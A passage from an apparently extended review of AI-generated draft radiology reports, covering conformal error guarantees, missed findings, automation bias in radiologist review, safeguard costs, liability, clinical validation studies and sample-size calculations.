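4. The software sorts the new drafts by p. With m new drafts and an error limit α, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p is at most α × k / m, and releases the first k drafts.

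Suppose there are 499 calibration cases, 100 new drafts and a limit of 10%. If four unacceptable calibration drafts scored at least as high as a new draft, its p is 5/500, or 0.01. The software can release that draft if at least ten of the new drafts have a p of 0.01 or less.

The method guarantees that, on average over many batches, at most a share α of the released drafts is unacceptable. This holds for any drafting model and even for a poor predictor, though the method would then release few drafts. But the guarantee doesn't apply to individual drafts, and a single batch can exceed the limit. In tests on chest X-rays, Gui and colleagues found that the limit held and that about 500 reference cases were enough for the method to be useful.

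The guarantee assumes that new cases are statistically interchangeable with the calibration cases. A new scanner, a different mix of patients or an updated model can break this assumption, and the software would keep releasing drafts as before. Bai and Jin extend their related method to some shifts in the inputs. Such corrections generally require the relationship between inputs and outcomes to stay the same, so they would not cover a change in how radiologists write the reference reports.

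The value of a guarantee also depends on how "acceptable" is defined. Gui and colleagues counted a draft as acceptable if at least 12 of its 14 CheXbert labels matched the original report. A draft that missed a pneumothorax but got everything else right would pass with 13 matches. A stock normal report could also pass when the patient has two serious findings.

*A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of definition against radiologists' judgment. The radiologists checked ten drafts for each of 97 studies against the images and found 39% of the drafts acceptable. They also rejected 30 of the 97 original reports. GREEN scores correlated fairly strongly with the radiologists' verdicts (0.70), but CheXbert scores showed no positive correlation.

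The conformal methods in this study offer a different guarantee, which is that a set of several drafts will contain at least one acceptable one. The team used CheXbert to calibrate two methods for a 70% success rate, then checked the results against the radiologists' verdicts. One method reached only 67% to 68%, with about five drafts per set. The other reached 75% to 76%, but its sets contained nearly all ten drafts, and a radiologist would be better off writing the report than searching that many for one that may be acceptable.

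### Why omissions are harder to flag

ReXTrust and RadFlag both score statements in the draft, so they can't detect findings that the draft omits. Zhang and colleagues leave omissions to other methods. Software could flag findings that appear in most of the repeated reports but not in the draft, which would catch occasional omissions. But if the image encoder doesn't capture a faint pneumothorax, all of the reports will probably omit it.

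A detector can at least score an explicit "no pneumothorax", but high confidence in such a statement can be justified and still be useless. In the Seoul emergency study, 9 of 478 patients had a pneumothorax. A model that ignored the image and always reported no pneumothorax with 98% confidence would have been almost perfectly calibrated while missing all nine cases.

Finding omissions therefore requires a separate search of the image. *RadRef* (2026) describes a score that lists findings from the image and checks whether the report covers them, giving more weight to clinically important ones. It needs no reference report, so it could in principle run on live drafts. The list can also miss findings, so a hospital would need to test it on cases where the drafting model missed something. A method that detects 90% of all pneumothoraxes may detect far fewer of those the drafting model missed,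 because faint or hidden cases are hard for both.

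## Radiologist review as a safeguard

The fourth premise is that the radiologist notices and corrects the errors in a draft. This is a stronger assumption than the third premise, which is only that the radiologist is able to notice them. A radiologist who would spot a small pneumothorax if a colleague mentioned it may still sign a draft that omits it, because nothing in the draft prompted a second look at the edge of the lung.

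Whether review makes up for a model's errors depends on three quantities:

final error rate = draft error rate × (1 − share corrected) + errors the reviewer adds

The last term covers errors that the radiologist introduces into the signed report, for example by deleting a true finding. The MAIRA-X study reported critical error rates of 4.6% for drafts and 3.0% for radiologists' own reports. At these rates, reviewers who add no errors must correct at least 35% of the faulty drafts to match the unaided rate. If they add errors to 1% of reports, they must correct about 57%.

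| Share of faulty drafts corrected | Final error rate, reviewer adds none | Final error rate, reviewer adds 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| 35% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 57% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 75% | 1.2% | 2.2% |

These rates come from one health system, where reviewers graded the drafts instead of editing and signing them, so another hospital's rates could be quite different.

### Experiments with draft reports

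The experiment that comes closest to testing the fourth premise used simulated drafts. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one board-certified radiologist and two residents reported 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started from a standard normal template for half the scans and from a draft for the other half. GPT-4 wrote the drafts by inserting findings from the original reports into the template, and in half the cases it also inserted one to three errors.

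Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 seconds with the draft. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per signed report with the draft and 0.38 with the template, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Those averages come to about 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. Acosta and colleagues conclude that drafts can speed up reporting while maintaining accuracy, but these are too few errors to show that accuracy held. The paper also doesn't report how many planted errors the readers corrected. The eight remaining errors could be planted ones that readers left in or new ones they added, so the study doesn't provide a value for either unknown in the relation above.

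The comparison also favoured the drafts. Apart from the planted errors, they contained the original radiologist's findings, whereas readers who started from the template had to find everything themselves. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, true or false, which would have drawn attention to invented findings but not to omissions. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a radiology AI company.

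Eun Kyoung Hong's team used drafts from a real model in two studies published in 2025. In the first, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without drafts. With drafts, reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, and agreement and quality scores improved, according to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports that sensitivity also rose for several findings, including from 84.3% to 90.8% for a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs). It also notes that the study's corresponding author had disclosed an employment relationship with the model's developer. These results are encouraging, but average gains don't show what the radiologists did when a draft was wrong.

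In the second study, five radiologists used the drafts to read 756 chest X-rays. As they got used to the drafts, the share they accepted without edits rose from 54.6% at the start to 60.2% at the end, and reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*.

If the model stayed the same and the later X-rays were no easier, the drafts did not get better, so the radiologists' standard for accepting them must have changed. They could have learned how the model uses words. A radiologist who has found that its "haziness" means the same as "opacity" may reasonably stop rewording it. They could also have become complacent. The increase means that 56 more of every 1,000 drafts go out unedited. If those 56 needed only a change of wording, the final error rate stays the same, but if ten of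 them contain a missed finding that the radiologists would have caught at the start, it rises by one percentage point.

Acceptance rates can't distinguish between these explanations. Investigators would need to check the drafts accepted early and late against an independent reference standard and see whether the share with errors had grown. Hong's team also cautions that greater comfort with the drafts did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports.

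### When the reviewer makes the draft worse

*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck et al., 2025) provides the best evidence on errors that reviewers add. Six residents and two medical students reported 35 bedside chest X-rays in three ways: in free text, on a blank structured template, and on the same template prefilled by an AI model. The model graded a fixed list of findings and did not write prose. The reference standard was the majority vote of six radiologists.

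| Reporting method | Agreement with the panel (kappa) | Time per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.58 | 88 seconds |
| Blank template | 0.60 | 37 seconds |
| Template prefilled by AI | 0.71 | 25 seconds |
| AI alone | 0.81 | not applicable |

The prefilled template made the readers more accurate, but they would have agreed with the panel more closely if they had accepted it unchanged, so their edits must have done more harm than good. The investigators had described the AI as a work in progress, and six of the eight readers reported low trust in it, so they may have overruled it too often. Some of the harm may be slight, since the score also penalises differences in severity, such as calling a moderate effusion mild. Specialists' edits might have improved the template. Still, a hospital can't assume that readers' edits do no harm, and warning readers to distrust a model may increase that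 harm.

The blank template, which involved no AI, accounted for 51 of the 63 seconds saved per X-ray. Part of the time saving may also come from the narrower task, because the template had no entry for pneumothorax or bone abnormalities. When they used the template, readers looked less at the tops of the lungs, where a pneumothorax often shows.

CT results are more favourable to drafting. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Astra*, had six junior and mid-level radiologists write reports with and without drafts from their model at a hospital that had not contributed training data. Two senior radiologists scored the reports without knowing which had started from drafts. For chest CT, drafting time fell by 28.5% for the junior group and 30.7% for the mid-level group, and scores for completeness and accuracy rose. For abdominal CT, time fell less, by 16.1% and 6.1% respectively, while completeness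 scores rose by about 11% and accuracy scores by about 9%.

Wang and colleagues think abdominal scans took longer because radiologists had to check more suggested findings, which is what careful review should involve. They also say the drafts shifted some of the radiologists' effort from searching for abnormalities to verifying those the model had listed. This is efficient if the list is complete. In one case, the model missed a tracheal diverticulum (a small pouch in the windpipe) and the unaided radiologist missed a tiny lung nodule, while their combined report covered nearly everything. But a radiologist who spends less time searching may miss more of the findings that the model also missed, and the scores don't measure this separately.

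### Where the time saving comes from

AI drafts save time in nearly every experiment. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports that the average time to read a CT scan and prepare a report halved, from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes, but it leaves accuracy and safety to later studies. Radiologists in the study were asked whether the AI had biased them towards wrong conclusions. This is a weak test because a radiologist who noticed the bias would probably have corrected for it. A live deployment at Northwestern University saved 15.5% of documentation time without a measured loss of accuracy (Morton, *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*).

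Results from a Singapore hospital show how hard it is to tell whether radiologists using AI save time by typing less or by looking less at the images. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight board-certified radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays unaided and then, after a four-week break, reported the same X-rays with an AI tool that detects ten findings. They accepted or rejected each finding it suggested, and software put the accepted ones into a template.

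Median reporting time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds overall, and to 12 seconds for X-rays that the AI classed as normal. The hospital's usual system seems to have recorded times in whole minutes, so the exact reduction is uncertain. In 46.7% of cases, radiologists removed at least one finding that the AI had suggested, and in 3.1% they added one that it had not flagged.

Sridharan and colleagues treat both figures as signs of vigilance. The removals are good evidence that radiologists checked what the AI suggested. The additions are harder to interpret. They may be rare because the tool flags findings so freely that it misses little, or because radiologists stopped searching when they saw a normal template. The study didn't assess accuracy, but the same radiologists had already reported the same X-rays unaided, so the team could do a partial check by counting the findings in the first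 report that were missing from the second.

*The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (2023), an older study of 18,680 chest X-rays in routine practice, found a similar pattern. When the detection tool found nothing, average reading time was 10.8 seconds with AI and 13.1 without it. When the tool flagged an abnormality, AI saved no time. Radiologists therefore sped up only on the scans where any error by the tool would be a missed abnormality. Many of those scans were truly normal, so some of the speed-up was probably harmless.

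AI tools can also make radiologists faster and more confident without making them more accurate. At the Technical University of Munich, five radiologists with one to six years of experience read X-rays from 1,200 patients unaided and with each of four commercial detection tools. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, three of the radiologists became faster and four became more confident, but no tool consistently improved their accuracy. Some radiologists were less accurate with certain tools than unaided because of extra false positives.

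### How many errors reviewers catch

None of these results gives the share of draft errors that radiologists corrected. The MAIRA-X study, *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, offers a rough substitute because three radiologists independently checked each report. They made 369 distinct corrections to the model's reports, but only 74 of these were made by more than one radiologist.

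If all 369 were real errors, the average reviewer caught between 40% and 47% of them, depending on how many of the 74 all three caught. That is between the 35% and 57% in the illustration. The estimate covers errors of every severity. Some of the corrections were probably matters of taste, which would make the estimate too low, while any errors that all three reviewers missed would make it too high. The reviewers were also deliberately looking for errors, which a radiologist with a long worklist may not do.

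Outside radiology, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and asked physicians to review them. Physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that they caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. Radiologists may do better because they can check the draft against the scan. If they did no better, the final error rate in the illustration would be between 3.1% and 3.5%, slightly higher than without drafts.

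### Automation bias in mammography and other tasks

The clearest experiments on automation bias used mammograms and short suggestions, not draft reports, so they are indirect evidence. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The investigators had chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

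| Experience | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions helped readers, which explains part of each gap, so the harm from wrong suggestions compared with unaided reading would be smaller than the gap. Sánchez also points out that real tools make far fewer errors than 12 in 40 and that the readings had no consequences. But the high error rate could have made the effect look smaller, because readers had many chances to notice that the suggestions were unreliable. They might check even less with a tool that errs once in a hundred cases.

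Experience protects readers from AI errors to varying degrees. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans on which some of the AI's marks were false. On scans with false marks, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Readers can inspect and dismiss a false mark, but they have nothing specific to check when the AI gives a whole mammogram the wrong grade.

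Missing marks seem to be more dangerous than false ones. In the 2026 eye-tracking study described earlier, readers' sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed was 71% unaided but only 39% with AI. On the AI's false alarms, however, their specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI, according to AuntMinnie.

Less searching probably explains only part of the fall in sensitivity. On cancers the AI missed, using AI lowered readers' fixation rate from 0.47 to 0.44 per second and shortened their average fixation from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. These changes are small compared with the 32-percentage-point drop in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked directly at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not flagged it. If so, having radiologists look for longer would not be enough to prevent these misses.

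The relation at the start of this section should therefore be applied separately to omissions and false findings. Suppose that 46 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, 30 because of an omission and 16 because of a false finding. If radiologists correct 20% of the omissions and 75% of the false findings, they fix 18 drafts (39%) and leave 28 with errors. The final error rate is 2.8%, slightly better than the unaided 3.0%. But 24 of the 28 remaining errors are omissions. If fewer than 24 of the 30 errors in unaided reports were omissions, using the drafts would increase the number of missed findings.

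Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Departments where senior radiologists sign residents' reports have presumably always had some of this problem. But one faulty version of a model can give the same wrong advice to everyone in the department.

Model suggestions can still correct many more errors than they cause. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists diagnosed brain MRI cases with and without suggestions from the language model DeepSeek-R1. With the suggestions, 104 of 500 diagnoses changed from wrong to right and 24 changed from right to wrong, so accuracy rose from 77% to 93%. The 24 new errors resulted from automation bias, and reporting only the overall improvement would obscure them.

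### Measuring over-reliance

Measured over-reliance on AI depends on who decides that the AI was wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis with and without AI. They counted a decision as over-reliance if the student agreed with the AI when it was wrong. The rate was 15.6% of decisions when the team used labels from a public collection as the correct answers, and 7.8% when they used the judgment of a board-certified radiologist and two residents.

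The rate halved for two reasons. The panel considered 23 of the 50 X-rays too ambiguous to classify, and leaving these out lowered the rate from 15.6% to 11.4%. Replacing the original labels on the other 27 with the panel's lowered it to 7.8%. The students' behaviour was the same throughout. Agreement within the panel was poor (kappa of 0.38 on whether disease was present), and Baltay and colleagues don't claim that its labels are closer to the truth than the originals.

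The share of AI errors that the students rejected can be calculated from the published figures, though neither percentage reports it directly. With the public labels, the AI was wrong in 30% of decisions, and the students rejected 48% of those wrong answers. With the panel's labels, it was wrong in about 22%, and they rejected 65%. High-school students can't show how radiologists would behave, but the difference matters for any study of review, because reviewers might seem to fall short of the correction rate a hospital needs under one set of labels and exceed it under another.

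### Safeguards and their cost in time

The most common proposal is for radiologists to read the scan before seeing the draft. Filippo Pesapane's team, whose mammogram experiment was described earlier, suggests this along with a written record of the radiologist's impression, according to AuntMinnieEurope. The team's results give limited support for reading first, because radiologists followed altered advice almost as often when they saw it after deciding as when they saw it before.

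Two other experiments also had people decide before seeing the AI's answer, and some still abandoned correct judgments. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points. In Baltay and colleagues' experiment, by the public labels, students changed 59 right answers to wrong ones and 184 wrong answers to right ones after seeing the AI's answers.

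A first read may help more with omissions in a draft, because a radiologist who has already written "pneumothorax" will probably notice that the draft doesn't mention one. Neither the mammogram experiment nor the other two tested this. A hospital can also compare the written first read with the signed report to find out how often the draft changed a radiologist's mind, and in which direction.

Highlighting doubtful text takes less work to review, because radiologists can skip what isn't highlighted, but it can't show what the report left out. In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The probabilities can help only if they distinguish correct statements from incorrect ones, and the evidence on whether confidence scores do this was mixed.

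Training alone is unlikely to be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Physicians whose language-model advice contained serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no such errors. The course did not prevent this harm, but it may have reduced it, which the trial could not show because it had no untrained group.

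Some hospitals have a second doctor check the report. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a workflow in which a radiologist pastes the AI's draft into the reporting system and edits it, and a senior physician reviews and signs the result. If each doctor independently corrected 40% of the errors they received, they would correct 64% together. But the second doctor reads text that still has omissions from the AI's draft and that a colleague has apparently checked, so the true figure is probably lower.

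Audits can show whether the other safeguards work, although they can't protect the patient whose report is wrong today. In an audit, a radiologist who has not seen the draft rereads a sample of scans, and the department compares that reading with the draft and the signed report. Sánchez proposes monitoring how often clinicians overrule the AI and testing how well they perform without it, but says this still needs validation. The rate of overruling is not enough by itself, because a rate of 46.7%, as in the Singapore figures, could mean careful radiologists or a tool with too many false alarms.

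The time these measures take can be compared with the time drafts save. In Hong's first study, drafts saved 14.4 seconds per X-ray, or 4 hours per 1,000. The estimates below use assumed times and take the number of flags from the hypothetical detector in the discussion of confidence.

| Safeguard | Assumption | Hours per 1,000 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a brief impression before the draft opens | 10 seconds each | 2.8 |
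| Looking again at flagged drafts | 230 flags, 30 seconds each | 1.9 |
| Auditing 5% of reports | 50 reports, 2 minutes each | 1.7 |

Any one of these would still leave some time saved, but all three together would take 6.4 hours and make drafting slower than unaided reporting. A department could reduce the added time by limiting the first impression to a few dangerous findings, such as pneumothorax and misplaced tubes. Cutting back on audits is harder because so few drafts are faulty. If 4.6% are, 1,000 audited reports will include about 46 faulty drafts. If radiologists had corrected half of those, the 95% margin of error on that share would be about 14 percentage points either way, just small enough to rule out the 35% in the illustration.

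### Liability

The radiologist who signs a report is normally answerable for it. Sánchez explains that a clinician who follows a wrong AI recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

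Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result may affect how jurors judge a missed finding. Bernstein and colleagues (2026) gave 282 mock jurors a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it alone first and then again with the AI. Reading the scan alone first may therefore protect the radiologist legally even if it does little for accuracy.

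The AI was right in that case, but the main danger with a draft is that the model misses something and the radiologist signs it. AJMC notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce liability for such a miss. Earlier research found that jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist whose wrong conclusion matched the AI's. If real juries behave the same way, a radiologist who doubts a draft could be legally safer leaving it unchanged than overruling it, even when the scan gives good reason to overrule it.

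## Validation before and during clinical use

Most of the evidence so far comes from stored scans or from experiments in which no patient's care depended on the result. A hospital that plans to use a model's drafts needs validation to find out whether its own signed reports will contain more clinically significant errors than they do now. Validation usually proceeds in stages, because a hospital shouldn't expose patients to a model that a simpler test could have ruled out.

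### What each stage can establish

| Stage | What happens | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The model drafts reports on stored scans | Error rates in drafts, including for rare findings if the team collects enough cases | How radiologists use the drafts |
| Blinded reader study | Radiologists report with and without drafts, and graders don't know which is which | Whether drafts change speed and accuracy under test conditions | Behaviour on a long worklist |
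| Local test | The hospital repeats the retrospective test on its own recent scans | Whether accuracy holds for its patients and scanners | How radiologists use the drafts |
| Shadow deployment | The model runs on live cases, but clinicians don't see its output | Failures caused by late or missing data, and how many alerts to expect | How clinicians react to the output |
| Supervised live use | Radiologists edit and sign drafts | Time saved, and errors in signed reports if someone looks for them | Rare harms |
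| Monitoring | The hospital keeps measuring after launch | Whether performance changes | What would have happened without the model |

One study can cover more than one stage of validation. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, the Seoul emergency study, used stored scans and blinded graders, but nobody edited the draft reports.

When radiologists edit drafts, a study has to separate the effect of the drafts from the radiologists' skill. Wang and colleagues used a crossover to test their CT model, Astra. Each radiologist reported half of a set of 40 scans with drafts and half without, then swapped the halves after two weeks, so every radiologist and every scan appeared in both conditions. But 40 scans are too few to measure rare errors, because at an error rate of 3%, only about one report in the set would be expected to contain an error.

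Small groups of readers cause a similar problem. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026), AI drafts cut one radiologist's writing time by 27% and another's by 11%, but a third took 9% longer. The average saving of 8% could be due to chance, and three other radiologists might have saved a lot of time or none.

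Hospitals may be most tempted to skip the local test, because the developer has already published results. Slides from a collaboration between the American College of Radiology and several hospitals, published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), state that "pre-market testing is not enough" and include a validation step at each site.

### The Northwestern study

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes shadow deployment and supervised live use of a model at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago. The model drafts reports on X-rays of any part of the body. It receives the current images, one earlier study, the reason for the examination and the name of the radiologist, presumably to imitate that person's style.

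Between November 2023 and April 2024, a limited group of radiologists could open a draft by choosing a template in their usual reporting software. The investigators compared 11,980 reports written this way with an equal number of earlier reports by the same radiologists, matching the mix of chest and other X-rays. They excluded reports that trainees helped write.

| Measure | Before the model | With drafts |
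|---|---|---|
| Mean documentation time | 189.2 seconds | 159.8 seconds |
| Reports with an addendum | 16 of 11,980 (0.13%) | 17 of 11,980 (0.14%) |
| Reports sent for peer review | 400 | 400 |

Documentation time fell by 29.4 seconds, or 15.5%, with a margin of error of ±21.5 seconds. The team found no evidence of a change among radiologists who did not use the model, so a general speed-up at the hospitals is an unlikely explanation. Radiologists signing drafts untouched does not explain the saving either, because the median radiologist's report differed from the draft by about 31 word changes per 100 draft words for chest X-rays and 63 for other X-rays.

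For the peer review, radiologists graded 800 reports without knowing who had written them or whether a draft had been used. Their four-point scale separated critical findings, those that would change the patient's immediate management, from the rest. Reports written with and without a draft did not differ significantly in clinical accuracy (p = 0.41) or text quality (p = 0.06).

The shadow deployment tested the same drafts as a source of urgent alerts. From February to April 2024, software searched the draft reports on 97,651 X-rays for signs of an unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention, but did not show the alerts to clinicians. It flagged 78 X-rays, about one a day, and the radiologist's final report confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of them.

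The final reports contained 33 pneumothoraxes that met the team's criteria for an alert and had led the radiologist to contact the treating clinicians. The software flagged 24 of them (a sensitivity of 72.7%) and missed nine. With only 33 cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 55% to 87%. In eight of the nine missed cases, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain, while the model's draft said there was no significant pneumothorax. The specificity of 99.9% is less impressive than it looks, because software that never flagged anything would have scored 100%.

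The best argument for the alerts is their speed. They were ready a median of 24 seconds after the scan, whereas radiologists contacted the treating team after a median of 24.5 minutes. An alert might have stopped the emergency department from sending one patient home after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax. The department called the patient back six hours later.

Running on live data also exposed a fault that a test on stored scans could easily have missed. Six patients who did not meet the alert criteria were flagged because their location and earlier reports had reached the electronic record late. In an archive, those fields would already have been filled in.

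### Why similar results do not prove equal safety

The Northwestern study is good evidence that drafts can save time in routine work. Its evidence on safety is reassuring but much weaker, for reasons that would apply to most studies of this kind.

The investigators did not assign drafts at random. The hospitals chose who got access, each radiologist in the analysis had used the model at least ten times, and using a draft was optional. The earlier reports were consecutive, but the later ones were only those for which a radiologist had chosen the template. If radiologists tended to choose it for simple X-rays, reporting with drafts would appear faster and safer than it was. Radiologists who were enthusiastic about the model may also have contributed a disproportionate share of the reports. The 12 radiologists who read chest X-rays with drafts had a median of 202 reports each, but at least a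 quarter of them had about 940 or more.

The peer review was too small to rule out a serious increase in errors. If 3% of reports in each group of 400 (12 reports) had a critical error, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 2.4 percentage points, so the true rate with drafts could be as high as 5.4%. The graders were unanimous on only 61% of reports, and such disagreement tends to make any real difference harder to detect.

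Addenda are an even weaker measure. Radiologists add one when somebody notices a mistake after signing, so most errors never produce one. At Mayo Clinic, 3% of radiologists' own reports were found to contain critical errors. At that rate, the 11,980 earlier Northwestern reports would contain about 360, but only 16 had an addendum. Counts of 16 and 17 are also so small that the underlying rate could have halved or doubled.

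The pneumothorax figures may also leave out some cases. The reference standard was the radiologist's final report, and some radiologists could already open drafts during the shadow period. If a draft led a radiologist to overlook a pneumothorax, the final report would omit it too, and the case would be missing from the count of 33.

A larger sample does not correct for differences in cases or readers. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports preliminary results that Aidoc, a radiology AI company, released on November 30 for its drafting system. Specialists reviewed more than 20,000 reports without knowing which radiologists had used the system. On CT, they found discrepancies in 2.4% of reports written with it and 4.4% of those written without it. On chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%. These are among the most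 favourable accuracy results for any drafting system, and chance is an unlikely explanation in a sample of that size. But if radiologists or departments decided when to use the system, easier cases or better readers could account for some of the gap, and only random assignment would rule this out.

### What 101 studies add up to

The systematic review by Huang, Zhu and Ni covers research published up to May 2026. Only five of its 101 studies were prospective or took place in real workflows. The reviewers rated none of the studies as having a low risk of bias. They rated the risk as moderate in 15, high in 72 and serious in 14.

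The reviewers had planned to combine results wherever at least two studies had measured the same outcome in a comparable way, but no outcome qualified. Some investigators counted reports, others counted ratings, and many recorded only which report readers preferred. Only six studies contributed to the safety assessment, and the reviewers rated the certainty of that evidence as very low, meaning the true effect could differ greatly from the published figures in either direction.

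All 68 technical studies were weak in how they dealt with failed reports. A model may produce nothing, stop halfway or repeat a sentence until it reaches its length limit. If investigators drop those cases, the error rate covers only the scans the model could handle, and the dropped scans may well be the difficult ones. The Northwestern analyses also included only X-rays for which the model had produced a draft.

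The reviewers excluded preprints and assessed the technical studies with their own checklist, which nobody has formally validated. They also do not cite the Northwestern study, so they may have missed other prospective work. Including that study would not change the conclusion, because it does not settle whether the models are safe either.

### A randomised trial, and what it measured

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, published in May 2026, describes a trial of the Janus-Pro-CXR model at three Chinese hospitals. The investigators randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists to work with or without the model's draft reports. For each of 296 patients, one radiologist from each group wrote a report, and a senior radiologist revised both reports before the hospital issued a final one.

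| Outcome | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per report | 147.6 seconds | 120.6 seconds |
| Quality score (out of 5) | 4.12 | 4.36 |
| RADPEER-based agreement score (higher is better) | 4.14 | 4.30 |
| Patients diagnosed with pneumonia | 36.1% | 52.4% |

Because it used random assignment, this study is the best evidence so far that drafts can help junior radiologists write better reports faster. It provides much less evidence about safety because the investigators did not say how many reports had a clinically significant error.

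For example, the radiologists with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in about 48 more patients. The paper suggests that the drafts gave them the confidence to make a definite diagnosis from an uncertain observation. This is an improvement only if the patients had pneumonia. The trial used the hospitals' published reports as its reference, not CT. If many of the patients did not have pneumonia, the drafts led to unnecessary antibiotics and perhaps delayed the right diagnosis.

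The trial also excluded patients who had earlier chest X-rays, so the model never had to compare a new X-ray with an old one, which is one of its harder tasks. With only ten radiologists in each group, one group could have been better to begin with. The published analysis compared results patient by patient, which makes the estimates look more precise than a comparison of 20 radiologists can be.

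Syfrah's *Evaluating a Text-Prompt AI Assistant for Chest CT Scans (AI-REPORT Study)* describes a registered multicentre crossover trial, with a listed enrolment of 100, that will test whether AI drafts can speed up experienced radiologists without lowering report quality. The trial should show whether the drafts save time, but it is probably too small to detect a slight rise in serious errors.

### How many reports a test needs

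The 3/n rule used earlier applies when a test finds no failures. If each report fails independently with probability p, the chance that n reports contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. A hospital that checks 3,000 reports and finds no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

That standard is hard to meet. A single failure in 3,000 reports raises the upper bound to about 0.16%, and the hospital would need about 4,700 reports with no more than that one failure to bring it below 0.1%. Even a model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing 3,000 reports without a failure.

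The choice of reports for the test also matters, because unselected X-rays may include few or no urgent cases. At Northwestern, urgent, unexpected pneumothoraxes occurred in 33 of 97,651 X-rays, or about one in 3,000. A model that could not detect them at all would have a 36% chance of passing a test on 3,000 unselected X-rays, because that is the chance that none of the patients had one. At Northwestern's rate, collecting the 60 cases needed to show a miss rate below 5% would take about 178,000 X-rays, or nearly five months of work for 12 hospitals. Searching the archive for past cases is much quicker.

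Comparing two error rates usually takes more reports than people expect. The standard formula for the number in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here, 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. A new study would need about 2,200 reports in each group to distinguish the critical error rates in the MAIRA-X study, 3.0% and 4.6%. With 400 in each group, as in the Northwestern peer review, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 3% only if the rate reached about 7.4%.

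The formula assumes that the reports are independent, but reports by the same radiologist tend to share their author's strengths and weaknesses. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of reports per radiologist and ρ measures how alike those reports are. If a trial assigns whole radiologists to one group or the other, with 100 reports each and a ρ of only 0.01, the multiplier is 1.99. Each group then needs about 4,500 reports from 45 radiologists. Crossover designs need a smaller sample because they compare each radiologist with themselves.

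### Choosing a non-inferiority margin

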